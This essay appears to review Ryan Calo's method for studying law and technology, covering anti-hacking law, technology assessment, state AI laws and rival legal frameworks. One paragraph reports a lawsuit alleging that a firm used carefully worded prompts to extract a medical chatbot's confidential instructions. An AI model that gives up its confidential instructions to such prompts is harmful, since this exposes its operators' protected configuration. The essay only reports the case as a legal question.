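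In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. This gives researchers some of the protection that Calo's team wanted. But a later administration can withdraw the policy, and companies can still sue under the Act. The policy covers only research on security flaws, so someone who tests a hiring system for racial bias may not qualify.

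Chatbots have made the question more practical, since anyone can try to write a prompt that gets one to ignore its instructions. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which runs a chatbot for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical under the Act and other laws in federal court in Massachusetts. It alleged that Pathway had used carefully worded prompts to extract the chatbot's confidential instructions, and had gained access with false credentials. Because of the allegation about credentials, a court could decide such a claim without ruling on whether the prompts alone were hacking.

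### Cochlear implants

Surgeons place cochlear implants in the inner ear to stimulate the hearing nerve, which gives some deaf people a sense of sound. Wu and Lavrenteva both list cochlear implants among the chapter's cases, but neither describes Calo's analysis or conclusion. Lavrenteva says the three cases together show how the method can help steer technology towards public benefit, and not only restore a past order.

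### Technology assessment, researchers and whistleblowers

Calo ends the book with his hopes for policy, and he has expanded on them in interviews. He wants much more technology assessment, in which experts study a technology's likely effects to inform lawmakers. The Office of Technology Assessment did this for Congress on subjects such as genetic modification and nuclear power. It closed just as the commercial internet was starting, and Calo wonders what the internet and AI would look like if the office had survived.

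Calo told Future Knowledge that he thinks the office lost its funding because it was so influential. The Republican majority that closed it presented the decision as a budget cut, and critics had complained that its reports arrived too late to be useful.

Calo also told Hendrix that the United States had abandoned technology assessment, which is too strong. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that writes technology assessments. Calo points to other sources of expertise, including the Congressional Research Service, the technologists at the Federal Trade Commission and a fellowship that places engineers in congressional offices. He is also encouraged that state attorneys general have become more active in holding technology companies to account. But he sees no substitute for a large body of experts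 from many fields that works for Congress.

A new office could help Congress avoid mistakes like Nevada's, but it couldn't make Congress act. The old one closed because Congress no longer wanted to pay for it.

Calo also wants the law to protect people who discover what is wrong with a technology. Outside researchers found that Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in emissions tests than on the road, and a whistleblower helped expose Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. But when New York University researchers tried to document political advertising on Facebook, the company sent them a letter demanding that they stop. Calo says the letter ostensibly relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

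An exemption from the Act would remove only one obstacle. Calo told UW News that researchers also lack access to the data and platforms they need to study. Researchers can measure a car's exhaust without the manufacturer's help, but they can't see which adverts Facebook shows to millions of other people unless the company cooperates, its users volunteer their data, or a law requires disclosure.

### State AI laws and federal pre-emption

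Calo wants states to keep experimenting with AI laws. He told UW News in March 2026 that almost no regulation impedes AI in the United States. Colorado and Texas have laws that resemble Europe's approach to managing risk, and other states have addressed narrower problems such as deepfakes and social media bots. He thinks it makes no sense to remove these few laws to compete with China, which has its own AI laws. Calo has also testified on the need for national approaches to AI and privacy, according to Dave Hansen of Authors Alliance, who introduced him at the book talk with Citron.

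Federal politicians have tried several times to override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Calo says the president has no power to tell the states how to legislate. The privacy group EPIC agrees and has contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since that December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

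Congress, by contrast, can override state laws when it regulates commerce between states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) specifies that the draft would override state laws related to AI development, so state laws on how people use AI, such as those on deepfakes, might survive.

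The distinction between developing AI and using it matters for Calo's argument. A state can run a fairly contained experiment on delivery robots because they travel on its pavements. The effects of a rule about training AI models are harder to contain. Companies sell the same model everywhere, so one large state could set the rule for the whole country. This is a stronger argument for federal law than competition with China. But it supports replacing state rules with good national ones, and a safety group quoted by Roll Call said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

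States were still free to experiment in early December 2026. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to outlast the November midterm elections, but thought the results could lead to a federal standard.

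## What do reviewers and rival approaches say against it?

The book's reviewers like it. Lavrenteva, of the University of Exeter, writes that it gives the field a coherent, teachable method, which it has long lacked. Gervais, writing in Jotwell, praises Calo for making scholars slow down and thinks the book would work well in the classroom. Wu, a doctoral student at the University of Ottawa, finds the method useful for rereading older work and planning new work. Masaryk University's law and technology journal has also published a review, *Overcoming Technology's Myths* (2026).

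Gervais's praise is weaker evidence than the rest because the editors of Jotwell, the Journal of Things We Like (Lots), ask contributors to write about work they admire. Its *Mission Statement* says the journal will be "positive without apology". Gervais also says he once attempted a similar project, which may make him a sympathetic reader as well as a well-informed one.

Nobody except Calo seems to have published a study that applies the four steps. The book is only a year old, and legal scholarship is slow to appear. Use of the method would also be hard to detect, because Calo wants authors to work through the steps before they write and doesn't ask them to mention the steps. The reviewers could therefore judge the method only by Calo's own applications.

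### Power and inequality

Lavrenteva's and Gervais's main reservations overlap. Lavrenteva notes that Calo acknowledges feminist theory and political economy, the study of how economic and political power affect each other, but builds his framework largely on affordances. She thinks the framework would suit more kinds of research if he integrated these perspectives more fully. Gervais suspects that readers will want more about power and inequality in the governance of technology. Neither says which step of the framework they would change.

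Calo can reply that authors may choose any normative baseline, as long as they state it. His list of possible baselines for Hendrix includes anti-racism. Authors can also discuss inequality in his second step, which covers who benefits from a technology and who bears its burdens, and in his fourth, which draws on lawyers' knowledge of who holds power.

This reply is only partial, because a baseline helps authors judge effects, while feminist theory and political economy also help them find effects. For example, people attach small Bluetooth tags to their keys, but some have hidden the tags in a partner's car or bag to follow her. An author who asks what a typical buyer can now do will write about lost keys, while one who knows the research on domestic abuse will immediately ask who else could be tracked. Value sensitive design could lead Calo to the same question, since the woman being followed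 is an indirect stakeholder, but only if he thought to look for her. A political economist would also ask what the manufacturer stood to gain or lose by protecting people who had never bought a tag. Affordances don't lead to that question, because it isn't about what anyone can do with the product.

Hendrix asked Calo directly about power, having just read that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement was buying iris scanners, facial recognition apps and phone-hacking software as part of spending that ran to billions of dollars. Calo agreed that society was far out of balance with its technology, and gave Prohibition as a precedent. It ended in 1933, but Americans still have less protection from police searches in their cars than elsewhere, partly because the police once needed to look for smuggled alcohol. He expects law enforcement to keep its new surveillance equipment in the same way, even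 if the politics change. This is a good point about how powers outlast the reasons for granting them, but Calo seems to have drawn it from his knowledge of search law. An author who followed his four steps without that knowledge could easily miss it.

Gervais's own defence is that scholars who share a method can revise it to account for such criticisms. The revision could be small. The second step might ask who paid for the technology, who profits from it, and who would find it hard to object. Authors could answer these questions whatever their baseline, so Calo could remain neutral between baselines. They could still conclude that inequality mattered little in a particular case, but they would have to state that conclusion.

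### Wu's two alternatives

Wu ends by sketching two other ways to study law and technology. One, the "reverse approach", starts with law and ends with a conclusion about technology, the opposite of Calo's order. The researcher collects the laws aimed at a technology, such as all legislation that mentions "autonomous vehicles", states a normative baseline, and judges whether the laws succeeded by that standard. The researcher then works out which features the lawmakers treated as essential and whether the legal definition covers too much or too little. Wu borrows from the social construction of technology, an STS framework associated with Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, and adds the judgements and practical aims it lacks.

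Nevada's driverless car law would be a natural subject. A researcher could collect the 2011 statute, the later regulation and the 2013 amendment, and ask whether they controlled the testing of driverless cars without burdening ordinary drivers. The list of exclusions would show that Nevada's lawmakers came to distinguish a car that drives itself from one that merely helps its driver. A second state could have learned from this before drafting its own law.

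The reverse approach is less useful when a technology is so new that nobody has legislated about it, which is when Calo most wants lawmakers to think ahead. It can also give a lopsided picture of the law. A search for statutes that mention autonomous vehicles would miss negligence law, which decides who pays after many crashes but doesn't mention technology.

In Wu's "ambiguous approach", an author explores several definitions of a technology without settling on one. The author looks for uncertainties and contradictions among the definitions, asks how these affect the way people understand and use the technology, and judges the legal results against a stated baseline. If the results are bad, the author can propose either reducing the ambiguity or writing law that works despite it.

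For example, people use "self-driving" both for a Waymo taxi with nobody at the wheel and for a Tesla whose owner must keep watching the road. The shared name may lead the Tesla owner to trust the software too much. After a crash, the owner may think the company was driving, while the company blames the owner for not paying attention. A legislature could restrict how companies use the word. It could also make liability depend on whether anyone was supposed to be watching, so that the definition of self-driving would matter much less.

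Wu calls these approaches starting points for future work and doesn't test either on a full case. They are also partly compatible with Calo's method. An author could use the ambiguous approach as a longer version of Calo's first step, and would then know which disputes over definition change the legal outcome.

### A method that doesn't ask what is new

The most developed rival method comes from law professors Rebecca Crootof of the University of Richmond and BJ Ard of the University of Wisconsin. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) set out their framework for adapting law to new technology before Calo's book was published. They now call it Techlaw Uncertainties and have published *Technology Law*, which University of Richmond's *Technology and the law* (2026) describes as the first open-access coursebook on the subject. The October 2025 draft of the coursebook describes the method's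 three moves.

The analyst first identifies what is uncertain in the law: whether an existing law applies, what the law ought to do, or which institution should decide. The analyst then chooses between a permissive stance, waiting to see what happens, and a precautionary one, regulating early. Finally, they compare stretching existing law, making new law, and rethinking the whole regulatory regime. Crootof and Ard aim for a solution that works for now and expect lawyers to repeat the exercise as circumstances change, so they describe the method as one for "re-solving" problems.

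Calo's first step pays particular attention to what is novel in a technology. Crootof and Ard deliberately leave out the question "What is new?" because they think it draws scholars towards the rare cases that are hard to handle under the law, and so makes the pacing problem look like the whole subject. Most innovations cause no trouble. The latest Honda Civic is clearly subject to the same speed limits as last year's model, and it is worth understanding why that case is so easy. Old technologies can also raise new legal questions when people start using them differently.

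Remote repossession shows how the two methods would begin. If a borrower missed a payment, the lender could order a connected, self-driving car to drive itself away. Crootof studied this with her own method in a 2024 article, and describes the analysis in *Technology Law*. She first asked how existing repossession law should apply, and looked to its purpose of protecting public safety. She then looked for other uncertainties and found interests that the law had protected implicitly, including a degree of due process and the chance to deal with a human being. She concluded that legislators should write these protections into law early, because judges who decide one lawsuit at a time are badly placed to consider them all.

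Calo would first ask what sets the car apart from older ways of repossession, and which of its features could have been designed differently. The self-driving feature might matter less than the remote connection, since lenders can already use a connected device to stop a car from starting. He might then widen the study to any lender that can control a borrower's property from a distance. At the second step he would ask what the lender can now do, and would notice that it no longer needs to send a person, who might have seen a child asleep in the back seat.

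The two methods could well end with the same recommendation. Starting from legal uncertainty keeps the analyst close to questions that a court or legislature has to answer, but it helps less with imagining other forms the technology could take. Calo's starting point helps with that, though it may tempt authors to exaggerate novelty, which would conflict with his own view that technology only seems exceptional.

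Crootof and Ard's method does take better account of power than Calo's. When they choose between waiting and acting early, they ask who will have to campaign to change the law if the choice proves wrong. If regulators wait, that burden falls on the people the technology harms, who may be scattered and poorly informed, while early action puts it on those who would benefit from the technology, who may include large companies with lobbyists. This question is close to what Gervais found missing from Calo's book, and Calo could easily add it to his fourth step.

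### The case for leaving technology to the common law

Calo, Wu, Crootof and Ard all assume that lawyers should examine technologies closely and may find reasons to regulate them. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (Harvard Journal on Legislation, January 2026) that legislators should usually hold back. He wants courts to deal with most new technology through the common law, the body of general rules that judges develop case by case. His article grew out of remarks at a conference in January 2025, ten months before Calo's book appeared, so it did not begin as a reply to the book. It cites Calo's 2017 primer on AI policy among the leading recent work on regulating the digital age.

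Dickinson first argues that existing law handles new technology better than people expect. One example is ChatGPT's false statement that an Australian mayor, Brian Hood, had been imprisoned for bribery. Defamation law can cover such a statement because it has never required a human author. It requires someone to publish a damaging falsehood with the necessary degree of fault, and a company can do that by designing its product carelessly or by leaving a statement up after learning that it is false. After a telephone directory misprinted a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear", a Georgia court allowed a claim over the error.

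He accepts that driverless cars are harder, because a crash may result from a neural network's behaviour rather than a mistake anyone can point to. Even so, he thinks judges have suitable tools. They can hold a manufacturer strictly liable, presume it was careless if that kind of accident rarely happens without carelessness, or leave the loss to insurance.

Dickinson's case against early statutes rests partly on what the economist Friedrich Hayek called the knowledge problem. To write good detailed rules for driverless cars, legislators would need to understand the sensors and software, the local roads and weather, and how much risk people in each community will accept. Nobody has all this knowledge, and people often discover their own preferences only when they have to choose. Dickinson did not know how much fire insurance he wanted on his new house until he bought some. He concludes that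 more data and better AI will not solve the problem.

Dickinson also expects large companies to shape any law aimed at them, because they care about it far more than the average voter does and know more than the regulator. The resulting law may benefit them. When Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state because of the burden of complying.

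Nevada's first driverless car law fits this account well, since Calo himself says that Google asked for a law and the legislature based it on Google's car. But the two scholars agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both think the Federal Trade Commission's general power over unfair and deceptive practices already covers dark patterns, though that power itself comes from a statute Congress passed in 1914. Calo's proposal for augmented reality would change tort law, and courts could adopt it without a legislature. His fourth step also lets an author conclude that the government should do nothing.

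They differ mainly over whether to wait for harm before acting. A court can act only after someone has sued, which usually means after someone has been hurt. Calo told UW News that with good independent research and expertise in government, people could work out what might go wrong with a technology instead of watching the harm unfold for years, as they did with the internet. Waiting also gives a technology time to become harder to change, which is the second half of Collingridge's dilemma. Some harms may never produce a suitable lawsuit. If a city's cameras scan someone's face, that person may not know about it and may have no injury that a court would recognise.

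Dickinson's history of the elevator offers Calo some support on this point. Dickinson uses it to argue that ordinary negligence law was enough and that later legislation was often silly, such as New York's ban on women operating elevators before seven in the morning. But his footnotes include an 1880 case in which a man fell through an open door into an elevator shaft and lost his claim because he couldn't show how the door came to be open. In another case, from 1895, a court rejected a claim against an elevator manufacturer because the injured person had no contract with it. The footnotes also mention statutes that required automatic doors, which could prevent falls like the one in the 1880 case, for which the common law gave the man no compensation.

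The knowledge problem is harder for Calo to answer. Scenario planning helps with an uncertain future, and consulting stakeholders collects some local knowledge, but legislators can't learn from either what millions of people would choose. Calo's best answer may be his support for state experiments, since Dickinson also thinks such knowledge emerges through trial and error. He could add that an imperfect rule can be better than no rule. He told UW News that some laws promote innovation, because people are more willing to buy products when the law makes them feel safe.

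Calo says less about industry capture. A Senate staffer who works through the four steps is more likely to ask whether a definition fits every company's product or only the one under discussion. But the staffer still needs information that only the companies may have, and a legislator who wants to attract a company to the state can ignore what the staffer finds.
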